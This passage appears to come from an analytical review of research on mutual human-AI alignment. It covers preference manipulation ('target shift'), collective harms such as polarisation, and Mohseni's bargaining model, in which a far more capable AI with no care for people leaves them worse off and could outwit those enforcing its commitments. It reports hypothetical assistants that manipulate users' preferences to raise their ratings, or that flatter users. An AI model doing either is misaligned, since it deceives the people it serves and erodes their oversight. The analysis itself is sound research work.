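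The gain in success is large compared with the variation of about 5 percentage points between runs. But the human was simulated, with a 10% chance of updating its table of messages when it heard from the AI or the instructor, and a 5% chance of garbling a word. Real people get tired, develop their own theories about what a machine is doing and sometimes ignore it. The experiment shows that two networks can learn to cooperate, which engineers already knew, but it provides little evidence of how quickly or willingly a person would change.

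The baseline is also weak. Besides fixing the simulated human's behaviour, it switched off the instructor, the learned messages and the mapping between representations, any of which could account for the 15-point gain. For example, an instructor that gives useful hints might help even if the AI never changed. The differences in mutual adaptation and shared communication are even less surprising, because the baseline lacked most of what would have let the partners adapt to each other.

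A fairer test would keep all the components in place and vary only which partner learns. Suppose 60% of trips succeed when neither learns, 70% when only the AI does and 75% when only the human does. If 85% succeed when both learn, the separate gains of 10 and 15 points add up to the whole improvement. If 95% succeed, adapting to each other has added another 10 points. Li and Song's comparison can't show which of these is happening.

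Li and Song also tested 15 variants of BiCA, most of which changed a single setting, such as the size of a network or the penalty for using the instructor. These variants succeeded on 3% to 16% of trips, compared with 85.5% for the full method, even though the appendix describes the same grid task and time limit. They do not explain this gap. The variants' success rates are also all multiples of 1/32, which is consistent with one to five successes in 32 trips but not with the 500 trips per variant that the appendix describes. If each variant made only 32 trips, looser limits on change led to five successes and tighter limits to two, which is far too few to show whether the limits help.

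Li and Song acknowledge that they used simulated people, a simple grid and interactions of at most 80 steps, and call for tests with human participants. Their result is best treated as a demonstration that the method can run, not as evidence that mutual alignment works.

### When real people adapt

Working with a partner who also adapts can be harder than working with a fixed one. Suppose a person and an AI agent have to prepare the same salad but cannot talk. The person starts on a potato salad and the agent on a lettuce salad. If each then copies what the other did last time, they swap recipes and fail again, and this can repeat forever. If each switches only half the time, every attempt has a 50% chance that exactly one of them switches and they match. Successful adaptation therefore sometimes requires one partner to stick with its choice while the other switches.

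In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) trained agents for this kind of problem in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Each team could make any of three salads, and both partners had to contribute an ingredient. Training two learning agents together often fails to prepare them to work with people, because they can develop a private code. For example, one agent might step left to mean "tomato", which a new human partner would have no reason to know.

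The researchers avoided this by training in levels:

1. They wrote simple agents that followed fixed strategies and did not consider their partner.
2. They trained a second set of agents to adapt to the simple ones. These stood in for adaptive people.
3. They trained the final agent with the adaptive stand-ins, which no longer learned during this stage. It did not know which stand-in it would meet, so it had to work out both what its partner was doing and how the partner would respond.

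The final agent learned to wait in some situations and take the initiative in others. In a study with 25 people, agents trained this way succeeded more often than agents trained by existing methods, adapted within a round of play and seemed more responsive to their partners. This is better evidence than BiCA's because people played the game. But the experiment varied how the agents were trained, not whether the people could adapt. It shows the benefit of training an AI partner to account for changes in people's behaviour, in a small game with a shared goal.

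In *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (2025), a person and an AI system develop a shared set of signs, whereas players in the cooking game choose between salads that already exist. Neither partner alone decides what a sign means. The rule for accepting a partner's proposal comes from a standard statistical method. If a proposed name fits what the listener has observed at least as well as the current name, the listener accepts it. If it fits half as well, the listener accepts it half the time. Each side can therefore persuade the other, but only as far as the other's own observations allow. Again, the aim is for one pair to understand each other.

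Better coordination within a pair also doesn't guarantee that the pair will do better than one partner alone. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. A test of mutual alignment should therefore compare the pair with the better partner working alone, as well as with a system in which only the AI adapts.

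Outside the laboratory, people may adapt less than the theory assumes. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analysed conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot to track usage, language complexity, types of request and task completion over time. Individual users changed very little, and later heavy users already behaved differently in their early conversations. The user base as a whole changed, mainly because new users differed from earlier ones.

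For example, suppose 1,000 early users each devote 30% of their conversations to work, and 1,000 newcomers, who each have the same number of conversations, devote 60%. The average rises from 30% to 45%, although nobody has changed how they use the chatbot. A developer who saw only the average might conclude that people were adapting to it. But the study measured fairly broad features of use, so it could have missed changes in what people believed or how much they trusted the answers.

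Two other studies examine such changes more closely. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) studied eight people for two weeks, using a browser extension that asked them to reflect on a chatbot's help immediately after a conversation and again when related email activity followed. This could reveal, for instance, that a user liked a draft but regretted sending it, which ordinary preference feedback would miss. Eight people are enough to try out the method but too few to estimate how often this happens.

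The trial in *Tailored to you* (2026) is much larger. It randomly assigned 992 people to different conditions and had them talk to personalised models on five days, producing 4,960 conversations. The researchers planned their analysis in advance and measured how much people disclosed about themselves, how much they relied on the AI's suggestions, and how they viewed advice from AI and from other people. Views on advice matter for collective harm because a person who comes to prefer a chatbot's advice may stop asking friends for theirs. *Tailored to you* also cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) that linked AI use to lower satisfaction with human interaction. A user and a chatbot could therefore adapt to each other very well and still leave the user's friends worse off.

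### Pairs are not populations

The central objection to mutual alignment as a remedy for polarisation or homogenisation is that most of the research concerns one person and one AI system. The two can adapt well to each other and still add to a collective harm, just as a chatbot can satisfy each of its users and leave all of them worse off.

BiCA's limit on human change illustrates the problem. Suppose political views run from 0 to 100, with half the users at 40 and half at 60. Each user has their own assistant, and the limit lets it move that user by at most 5 points.

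| How users move | Where the two groups end up | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|
| Each group moves away from the other | 35 and 65 | 30 |
| Each group moves towards the other | 45 and 55 | 10 |
| Everyone moves up the scale | 45 and 65 | 20 |

Every user has moved exactly 5 points in all three cases, so a check on each pair would give the same result. But in the first case polarisation has increased by half, and in the second the public's views have become less varied. A limit on how far each person moves can't detect whether thousands of others have moved the same way. A stricter limit would make all these effects smaller, including any reduction in hostility that people might welcome.

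Moghaddam and Alipour's review shows that researchers have rarely looked beyond one person paired with one AI system. Of its 50 studies and other works, 32 dealt with such pairs and 12 with groups. Adaptation was mutual in only seven works, and only 11 observed people for more than one session. Among the group studies, five measured the group's state in detail and eight included some group-level intervention, but only two did both. The reviewers selected works to cover as many mechanisms as possible, so these shares don't describe the whole field precisely. Even so, they make it unlikely that a large body of evidence on mutual adaptation in populations has gone unnoticed.

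The reviewers also stress that a group's state is more than the sum of its members' states. In one study they describe, a single AI agent's behaviour spread through the way people treated one another over thirty rounds of a team game. An experiment that examined only each player's dealings with the agent would have missed this. Even these groups were small teams in which everyone could in principle observe everyone else, whereas the users of a commercial chatbot are mostly strangers.

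Over many rounds, mutual selection can also reduce variety even when the two sides don't conflict. *The Alignment Game* models a system that repeatedly learns from its own outputs after two parties have filtered them. The company that owns the model selects outputs for training, and the public decides which to share and keep. Depending on how closely their preferences match, the system can settle on a compromise, favour one side or undergo what the paper calls "consensus collapse".

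A simplified version shows how agreement can remove variety. Suppose a model produces replies A and B equally often, and both the company and the public slightly prefer A. Each party in turn sees random pairs of replies and keeps one from each pair, choosing A 73% of the time when the pair contains both. A's share is 62% after the company's choice and 72% after the public's. If the model learns to match this share and the process repeats, A's share rises to 89% after the second round and 96% after the third. B has nearly disappeared, although it was only slightly less popular and neither party overruled the other. *The Alignment Game* proves that no filtering process of this type can simultaneously preserve diversity, give both parties equal influence and make the result independent of the starting point.

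Mutual adaptation need not cause collective harm. If each user's assistant adapted to her knowledge and interests, people's work could become more varied. Assistants that helped users understand their opponents could reduce polarisation. The objection is that we can't predict from success within pairs whether the collective effect will be good or bad.

### Can the broader frameworks include society?

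A defender of mutual alignment can reply that BiCA is only its narrowest form. Shen and colleagues include people who never use an AI system but may be affected by it. McKinlay and colleagues make conflict between groups part of their definition, and Zeng and colleagues want values for a whole society. Collective harm is therefore an alignment failure under these frameworks, but not under many single-principal methods. Still, a broad definition doesn't reduce the harm unless someone can measure it and act on the result.

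For measurement, Shen and colleagues suggest large public opinion surveys and long-term analysis of how people's behaviour changes. They also report that AI's effects on behaviour, social relationships and society remain largely unexplored. Both methods could detect a rise in polarisation, but neither shows by itself that AI caused it. It is also unsettled how to act on such evidence. Shen and colleagues propose deciding which values AI should follow through democratic processes that combine people's views, but these would face the same difficulties as other ways of pooling views.

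Their emphasis on teaching people about AI is more distinctive. A user who knows that a chatbot picks facts to please her can give those facts less weight, which could weaken one route to polarisation without any change to the model. Teaching could also help with homogenisation where originality is rewarded. For example, a student who learns that her classmates are getting the same outline has a good reason to ask for a different one.

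Knowing about a shared harm is less useful when a person benefits from the choice that causes it. In the example of 1,000 chatbot users, even someone who fully understood the shared loss would have a selfish reason to choose the agreeing reply. Education would then need support from norms or rules that change what people gain from their choices.

*Rethinking AI Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes mechanisms of this kind. It attributes two failures of AI systems, false statements and a drift towards exploitative behaviour, to "feedback collapse", in which developers compress complex human values into fixed scores and stop updating them, so that training no longer tracks what is true or right. The paper proposes social reinforcement learning, in which AI agents learn in a social environment with peer criticism, reputations, observation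 by others and sanctions. Under this approach, alignment is continually negotiated instead of being a target that developers set once.

Sanctions could in principle address a harm that no user's feedback reflects. Suppose other agents or people can observe a chatbot's replies and penalise those that mislead users to please them. An agreeing reply is worth 2 points more to the user than a candid one, so if every misleading reply is caught, a penalty just above 2 removes the incentive to mislead. If only one in ten is caught, the penalty has to exceed 20. Most conversations with chatbots are private, so observers would catch few misleading replies without intrusive monitoring. Reputation may be even less reliable, because users who enjoy agreement might give a flattering chatbot a good reputation.

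The group may also punish the wrong behaviour. De Marzo and colleagues found that groups of AI agents could get stuck on an opinion their members leaned against, because they followed the majority. If such a group could also punish dissent, it might be harder to correct. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that standard methods assume errors in feedback are independent and scattered around the truth, but the people and systems giving feedback may share a bias or flatter one another. The task then changes from learning a reward to "judging the judges".

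Adding judges helps only with independent errors. If each of 101 judges is right 60% of the time and they err independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if 60% of them always favour a flattering but wrong answer, the majority will be wrong however many judges there are. Social reinforcement learning would therefore need a way to identify reliable critics without relying on their popularity.

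Institutions might provide one. In her talk *Alignment is social*, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield argues that human societies get people to cooperate through formal and informal processes that classify some behaviour as acceptable and some as not, rather than by giving everyone the same preferences. She suggests building AI agents that can recognise such norms, training models to justify their behaviour in debate with others, and developing genuine jury procedures.

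A jury is the most promising of these for addressing collective harm, because it could hear evidence about a whole policy instead of judging single replies, and its members could include people who never use the chatbot. But its verdict would change nothing unless developers had to follow it.

A direct test of mutual alignment would apply the earlier comparison to whole communities. People in some communities would learn how to question AI, while in others developers would change how the AI responds to users. A third set of communities would receive both changes and a fourth neither. Researchers could then compare hostility between political groups, the variety of people's work and the effects on non-users. Such a study would be far more expensive than a two-player game.

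## If AI changes what people want, what should it be aligned with?

Training on feedback scores an AI system by people's preferences. If the system also helps form those preferences, it can raise its score by changing the people who judge it. For example, a news assistant could learn to give a reader what she wants, or it could lead her to want something that is easier to provide. Either would raise her ratings. The second is a target shift, which is a change that an AI system causes in the preferences or values people use to judge it.

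Großmann suggests that widespread contact with AI systems could gradually make people across a society more willing to let them act independently. If a developer later asked the public how much independence its systems should have, it would partly be measuring the effect of its own products. Mutual alignment makes this problem harder to ignore because it involves changes in people as well as in AI.

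### A model with changing preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard mathematical model of an AI agent to cover this case. In that model, which Trivedi and colleagues also questioned, taking action a to move from state s to state s′ always earns the same reward, R(s, a, s′). Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, which includes her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), so she may score the same event differently on different days. The agent can also influence θ, because its action affects the probability of both the next state and the next θ:

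P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Sometimes one strategy is best under every θ the person could come to have, so the choice of θ doesn't matter. Carroll and colleagues call all other situations "normatively ambiguous". In these, the model doesn't determine the best strategy until somebody decides whether to use the judgement of the earlier person, the later one or some other version of her.

Suppose a reader wants to understand both parties' positions, and an assistant can send her a balanced or a partisan briefing each day. After two days of partisan briefings, she starts to enjoy seeing the other party attacked. The table shows each briefing's value to her, out of 10. Her reflective preference is what she would prefer if she knew how the assistant chose its material and how the briefings had affected her.

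| Preference | Balanced briefing | Partisan briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 1 |
| Partisan | 2 | 9 |
| Reflective | 5 | 3 |

Over ten days, the totals depend on which preference counts.

| Preference that counts | Ten balanced briefings | Ten partisan briefings |
|---|---|---|
| The one she has each day | 60 | 74 |
| The one she has at the start | 60 | 10 |
| The one she has at the end | 60 | 90 |
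| The reflective one | 50 | 30 |

An assistant that maximises her daily ratings will therefore make her more partisan. If the developer asked her on the tenth day to compare the two briefings, she would sincerely prefer the partisan one by 9 to 2.

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods make this choice implicitly. A recommender that learns from clicks resembles the first row of totals, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to the third row, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. These comparisons between simplified models show an incentive to influence people, but not how often trained systems act on it.

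### Why no single preference is a safe choice

Judging the assistant by the reader's original preference would protect her, but the same rule can trap other people in theirs. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob avoids conspiracy theories until an AI system exposes him to them, and then he wants to see more. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, then under this rule the system should keep him one, and should draw him back if he loses interest. Retraining the system may not help, because if it has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to stay one.

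In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it, however unhappy he became.

Reflective preferences avoid some of these problems, but nobody can observe them. The 5 and the 3 in the example are assumptions, and someone who thinks the reader would come to value loyalty to her party could reverse them. The numbers in the original and partisan rows could equally describe a man who dreads exercise but enjoys it after his AI coach gets him through two miserable sessions. Many people would approve of the coach and object to the news assistant, although the mathematics is the same. Carroll and colleagues make this point with alternative stories for Bob's case, and conclude that a model's formal structure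 may not reveal which preference should count.

A developer could instead limit how far ahead the system plans. If the assistant planned only five days ahead, it would gain nothing by changing the reader, because partisan briefings would earn 29 points in daily ratings over that time and balanced ones 30. Over six days, the partisan briefings would lead by 38 to 36. But a system that plans only a short way ahead can also miss harms that appear later. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks today but reduces users' trust in the site over time.

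Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. The most cautious, their own proposal, allows a system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every preference the person could come to have. Suppose that receiving no briefing is worth 5 points a day to the reader, whether or not she is partisan. Balanced briefings fail the test because she would value them at only 2 if she became partisan, and partisan briefings fail because she values them at 1 under her original preferences. No mixture of the two kinds passes either, so the assistant has to send nothing. The rule blocks the balanced briefings she asked for because of a preference she would have only if the assistant had manipulated her.

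### From one reader to a society

People also influence one another, and the conditions they live in change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, represented each person's values as a point, V, in a space with 60 dimensions. Of these, 40 stood for values that matter across society and 20 for those of local groups. The assistant keeps its own estimate of the user's values, M. A third point, E, stands for the values that would serve the person best in current conditions, and it moves over time. At each step, M and V change as follows:

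new M = M + λ(V − M)

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V) + s(N − V) + a small random change

The assistant learns about its user at rate λ and pulls the user towards its estimate with strength α. The user learns from experience at rate w and moves towards the average of their social contacts, N, at rate s.

Suppose that, on one dimension, a user is at 0.5, the assistant's estimate is 0.4, and the value that would serve the user best is 0.8. If α is 0.1 and w is 0.05, the assistant pulls the user back by 0.01 and experience moves them forward by 0.015, so they move towards 0.8. If α is 0.5 and w is unchanged, the assistant pulls them back by 0.05, and they move away from 0.8.

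Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" and report that the population did worse as α increased. They acknowledge that the name is unusual. In the equations, α measures how strongly the assistant influences the user, and an assistant could follow someone's values faithfully without influencing them at all. The result is therefore a warning about persuasive assistants with outdated information, not about faithful assistants in general.

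The equations also show why users might not notice. The table gives results for the simulation's default settings, with conditions drifting steadily by 0.002 per step. The last column shows how long users take to make up half the distance after a sudden change in conditions.

| α | User's distance from best values | User's distance from assistant's estimate | Steps to make up half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
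| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 80 |

Users in the model decide whether to rely on the assistant based on how well it matches their values. That match is equally close in all three rows, so they would use it more than 99% of the time even when both had fallen far behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". When they simulated an extreme shock, users with α at 0.5 were still badly adapted when the run ended 120 steps later, and they kept using their assistants. The researchers describe these users as trapped, but also prove that the population eventually recovers if conditions stop changing. Making the assistant learn faster, by raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5, would cut the distance in the bottom row from 0.24 to 0.08.

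### Networks and diversity in the simulation

When people's values fluctuated a lot at random, social influence helped, because learning from contacts averaged out some of the errors. But where groups lived in different conditions, strong social influence pulled them all towards a common average that suited none of them. For example, if conditions favour +1 for one group and −1 for another, and s equals w, the groups settle at about +0.33 and −0.33.

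Tomašev and colleagues present this "normative mode collapse" as one of the main risks, but personal assistants don't cause it in their basic model. Once conditions stop changing, each assistant comes to match its user and no longer pulls on them, so any convergence comes from contact between people. AI contributes in an extended version, where assistants also follow fixed values chosen by their developer. If α, λ and the pull of the developer's values on the assistant are all 0.1, and those values lie at 0, the two groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5 even if they never meet, which halves the distance between them. This might please someone worried about polarisation but not someone worried about homogenisation.

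The damage also depends on the structure of the network. In a random network, giving 10% of people badly outdated assistants made the whole population about 10% worse at tracking conditions. The damage was much greater when the network had a few highly connected people and they had the outdated assistants.

Institutions can add to the delay if they adapt to what people already value. Suppose they adjust as quickly as people learn from experience. With no influence from assistants, social change would proceed at half the speed it otherwise would, and with α at 0.5, it would proceed at one-seventh.

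All of these results depend on the assumption that E is the right place for people to be. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish useful change from harmful change, such as an erosion of human rights, which an assistant might protect people from by holding them to their earlier values. The same problem limits their proposed remedy, in which the assistant reduces its influence and learns faster when its user falls behind. The assistant would need to know which values the user ought to be moving towards. The basic model is also poorly suited to studying polarisation, because contact only draws people closer.

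### Loops between people and a shared model

Each assistant in that basic model learns from one person, but commercial chatbots learn from many people and talk to all of them, which creates a different feedback loop. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop could entrench false beliefs. A user tells a chatbot what she thinks, developers train the next version on conversations like hers, and the new version repeats the belief to her. She takes this as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects her own opinion.

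In their model, everyone tries to estimate the same quantity from noisy observations. Let a be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and b the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as to one's own. The group becomes confident in a false answer if

number of people × a × b > 1

With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 on both sides are enough for lock-in. With one person and a personalised AI, the weights would have to average more than 1, which means at least one side would trust the other more than itself. Below the threshold, the group finds the truth. Qiu and colleagues point out that trust may fall as groups grow, and that fact-checking and knowledge the AI acquires independently of its users would work against lock-in.

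They then simulated the loop with language models. One hundred agents, all running on GPT-4.1-Nano, started with opinions taken from an online debating forum. In each round they consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had summarised all their opinions. On each of four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about people, because the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, and experiments by De Marzo and colleagues showed that language models tend to follow a majority anyway.

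The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations on a website that offered access to ChatGPT models for a year. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users. They extracted the concepts people wrote about, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart two random concepts were in the tree. Their main tests used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

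Over the year, this measure of diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The researchers also tested whether the trend turned downwards when the website switched to a new version of a model. It did at all three switches they could study, but one of these results was not significant on most of the alternative measures. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, diversity fell after switches on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

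A sudden change on the date of a switch is more informative than a gradual trend, since most other influences change slowly. But a new version may differ from the old one in abilities and style as well as training data, and any of these differences could change what people ask about. The data therefore suggest that new versions affected the variety of users' messages, but they don't show that the models were returning users' own beliefs to them. Messages are also an imperfect record of belief. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary, say they don't yet know why the drops occurred, and call for randomised experiments.

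### Governing how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that searching for the one correct preference is a mistake. People form preferences through experience, tools and other people, so an AI system that interacts with them can't avoid having some influence. They object that Carroll and colleagues' most cautious rule would often recommend doing nothing. In their view, developers should estimate what would make a person's life go well and pursue it within limits on how the system may change her. They propose five:

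- **Inner coherence:** the system shouldn't set a person's immediate wants against her longer-term goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back at the end, she should still approve of what happened.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast compared with a baseline, such as what would have happened without the system.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system shouldn't increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
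- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

No experiment has tested these criteria, but three kinds of influence show how they might work.

**Persuasion.** The partisan briefings pass the test of reflective endorsement, because Kanwal and Tran define it by the preference a person has at the end, and here the assistant produced that preference. Bounded influence could stop the briefings, since the reader would have changed less without them. But it could also stop an honest argument that changed someone's mind about a war, and, like the limit in BiCA, it can't detect many people moving the same way. Epistemic integrity distinguishes better between such cases, since it would count against a selection of true facts that left the reader with a false picture of the other party. However, it doesn't apply to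 moral disagreement, and many political disputes are partly moral.

**Education.** Suppose a student only wants to pass her exam, but an AI tutor gives her a lasting love of mathematics. Compared with having no tutor, this is a large change in what she wants, and a strict limit on such changes would forbid it. Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline in education. The limit would then allow the change if a good human tutor would have had a similar effect, but it would still forbid an AI tutor from inspiring students far more than any human could. Correcting mistakes can also change what students want. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that some students' preferences about education rested on inaccurate theories, and changed when the students learned more accurate ones.

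A chatbot that flatters a bad writer by calling his novel brilliant gives him a false belief, so it fails on epistemic integrity. Vaguer praise is harder to rule out. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly but content. Her wants and values no longer conflict, so she passes the test of inner coherence, and she approves of the result. Only the limits on influence and factual error, and perhaps the concern for her future options, would count against the assistant.

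The criteria therefore depend on further choices, including the baseline, the limits and what counts as an error. Kanwal and Tran accept this. They also concede that comparing people with how they would have developed without AI gives the wrong answer when that path involves addiction or discrimination, because intervention may then restore a person's control over her life. Their framework makes such judgements explicit so others can challenge them, but it doesn't determine which changes are improvements.

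### Where influence becomes manipulation

We could depend less on those judgements by looking at how a system changes people instead of where they end up. Influence would be legitimate if it worked through accurate information and arguments that a person can examine, but not if it relied on deception or pressure. This standard fits many ordinary judgements. It lets us distinguish the tutor from the flatterer without deciding whether a student ought to love mathematics, and it is close to the minimum standard of accuracy and honesty that Kazeev and Phan propose. It is less helpful when a system is honest but repetitive, or when it chooses which of many true things to mention.

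Asking people in advance which changes they would welcome has a different weakness. Alice did this when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests. If the assistant always follows that instruction, it denies her the chance to change her mind for good reasons, but if it gives in whenever she asks, the instruction was pointless.

Others would let a fair public process set the standard. Großmann replies that this moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. Target shift adds another difficulty, because participants may have formed their views with the help of the systems they are judging.

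Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic despite these problems. People help their friends and children through changes of heart without a complete theory of whose preferences count, and AI systems might learn to make similarly acceptable compromises. But a chatbot may influence millions of people at once, whereas a friend influences only a few, who also have other friends.

Mutual adaptation doesn't settle what an AI system should be aligned with. A person and a system can come to fit each other closely because the system learned what she wanted, because she learned to want what it offered, or both. After a week, the partisan reader and her assistant suit each other better than on the first day. In the social-norms simulation, users stayed close to their assistants while both fell behind.

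## Would mutual alignment last if AI became far more capable than people?

Two partners can both adapt without adapting equally. A small supplier may rebuild its factory to suit its one large customer, while the customer changes little because it can buy from other suppliers. The objection from unequal power is that people could end up in the supplier's position if AI became far more capable than they are, and "mutual" alignment would then mostly mean people adapting to AI.

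Existing research can't show whether this is already happening. In Moghaddam and Alipour's review of 50 works, people adapted to AI in 12 and AI adapted to people in eight, but these counts don't measure how much either side changed. Li and Song concede that a technical limit on how much each partner changes doesn't determine how much influence AI should have on human thinking.

### What Mohseni proves and what he assumes

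Mohseni (2026) gives the most precise version of the objection in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. In biology, a mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. Mohseni argues from four premises against the hope that humans and AI will always need each other and that their relationship will therefore stay good for humans, whatever the AI cares about.

| Premise | Basis |
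|---|---|
| Mutualism lasts only while people are better off than they were before AI. | Definition |
| People are better off only if they have enough leverage over the AI or it is sufficiently aligned with them. | Proved in the model |
| As AI becomes more capable, people lose that leverage. | Assumed |
| AI stays sufficiently aligned only while misaligned variants are reliably sanctioned. | Proved in the model, if variants that keep more resources spread faster |

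If all four hold, mutualism with highly capable AI requires alignment, and alignment requires reliable sanctions. "Aligned" here means that the AI gives weight to people's welfare as an end in itself. People's leverage comes from the AI's dependence on what they supply and from the losses they could impose on it if cooperation broke down.

The argument depends most on the assumption that people's leverage over AI falls. Mohseni expects AI to stop depending on people if it can do all human work and robots can run the whole supply chain for computing. But he accepts that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case the AI might always need them, and the model does not rule this out.

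### When both sides can gain

The model divides one unit of resources between people and an AI. People's welfare is

1 − e^(−sx)

where x is their share of the resources and s is how productive those resources are in their hands. Before AI, people had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. If AI triples productivity, they need only one third of the resources to be as well off as before.

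The AI also needs people to have a certain share, because their labour and institutions support its work. Suppose that sustaining these takes one fifth of the resources. If people get less, the AI keeps only a fraction θ of its productivity. An AI with no care for people can gain from a deal that leaves them better off only if

θ < 1 − the larger of 1/3 and 1/5 = 2/3

Suppose the AI would produce 100 if it had all the resources and full human support. If θ is 0.6, it can produce 60 without people. Giving people 35% of the resources leaves it with 65, so both sides gain. If θ is 0.7, it can produce 70 without people and would give up less than 30% of the resources, which is too little to make people better off than before.

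This condition depends on how much of the AI's productivity relies on people, and greater capability alone doesn't change it. If the AI could produce 10,000 instead of 100, it would compare 6,500 with 6,000 and still accept the deal.

### Why people may still get a bad deal

The condition shows only that a good deal is possible. Bargaining guarantees each side no more than it would get if the talks failed. For people, that could be less than they had before AI, because they might lose a conflict or be outbid for land and energy. Mohseni's model selects the share that maximises

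(people's gain)^(1 − p) × (AI's gain)^p

where each gain is measured from the result of failed talks. The AI's bargaining power, p, runs from 0 to 1 and stands for advantages such as patience and speed.

Suppose θ is 0.1, so the AI depends heavily on people, but people would lose half their former welfare if talks failed. Any share between one third and 90% would benefit both sides. The table shows what people get.

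| AI's bargaining power | People's share | People's welfare, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 114% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 85% |
| Close to 1 | 20% | 71% |

The AI has nearly all the bargaining power, so it gives people just enough to keep them working and their institutions running. They accept because refusing would leave them with half their former welfare. Both sides prefer this agreement to conflict, but people would have been better off if AI had never existed.

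Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of settings. In 62.3% of them, a mutually beneficial deal was possible even if the AI did not care about people, but the two sides reached one in only 36.8%. These figures depend on the ranges he chose for the settings and are not probabilities.

A threat can give people leverage even over an AI that doesn't need them, but that leverage shrinks as the AI becomes more capable unless the threat grows too. Suppose people could destroy 40 units of the AI's output. If it produces 100 units, avoiding that loss is worth up to 40% of its resources, which is more than the one-third share people need. If it produces 1,000 and the threat stays the same, avoiding the loss is worth only up to 4%.

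### How much care would be enough?

Without leverage, people have to rely on the AI's care for them. In the model, the AI gives weight α to people's welfare and 1 − α to its own output. Suppose it needs nothing from people and has all the bargaining power. With productivity in human hands still tripled, people end up better off than before only if α is greater than

κ / (κ + 1.1)

where κ is the AI's output per unit of resources. The required weight is 0.48 when κ is 1, 0.90 when it is 10 and 0.999 when it is 1,000.

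These values depend on the units used for output and welfare. They approach 1 only if the AI's use for extra resources keeps growing relative to people's. If people's resources became more productive at the same rate as the AI, the required weight would stay at 0.48. When Mohseni repeated his tests with goals whose value didn't grow with capability, no combination required a weight of 0.9 or more. The claim that people would need almost perfect alignment is therefore much less secure than the claim that an AI needs some reason to leave them resources.

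### Joint values between unequal partners

Mohseni argues against the idea that mutual benefit can replace alignment. His argument doesn't apply to teaching people to question chatbots, or to training AI to respond well when its human partner changes.

It also does not refute the proposal by Zeng and colleagues for jointly designed values. They want developers to build empathy into AI while it is still controllable, much as adults teach a child, so that it will continue to care about people as it grows stronger. In Mohseni's terms, this is an attempt to raise α before leverage disappears.

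The difficulty comes when people and AI negotiate their shared values. If the AI already cares enough about people, its greater power may do little harm. If it doesn't, joint design could become another bargain that favours the stronger side. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no guarantee" of harmony and that failure on one side would mean overall failure. But they believe jointly designed values would give a superintelligent system good reasons to live peacefully with people.

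Those reasons might not last if the AI's power kept growing. Mohseni considers a two-period case where people can halt AI development after the first period. They will halt it if they expect worse terms later, even when some later deal would benefit both sides. A binding promise from the AI could prevent this loss, but the promise would have to remain enforceable even though the AI might eventually outwit its enforcers. He therefore recommends building such commitments while people can still halt development.

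### Could competition favour AI that helps people?

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines whether helpful AI could survive competition with other AI. In the model, systems that share a technology form a lineage, which grows as people or other systems deploy more copies. An "aligned" copy uses part of its resources to help people, while a "self-directed" one uses all of them to replicate. The terms describe only how the AI behaves, not whether it cares.

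Helping slows a lineage's growth in normal times, but it can work as insurance. A shared fault may disable every copy at once, and people may prefer to restore those that helped them. If they always identify these copies correctly and offer no other rewards, competition favours an aligned share of

f = p/c − (1 − p) × a

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each AI generation, c is the fraction of resources that helping costs, and a is the lineage's ability to restore itself, relative to people's ability to restore it.

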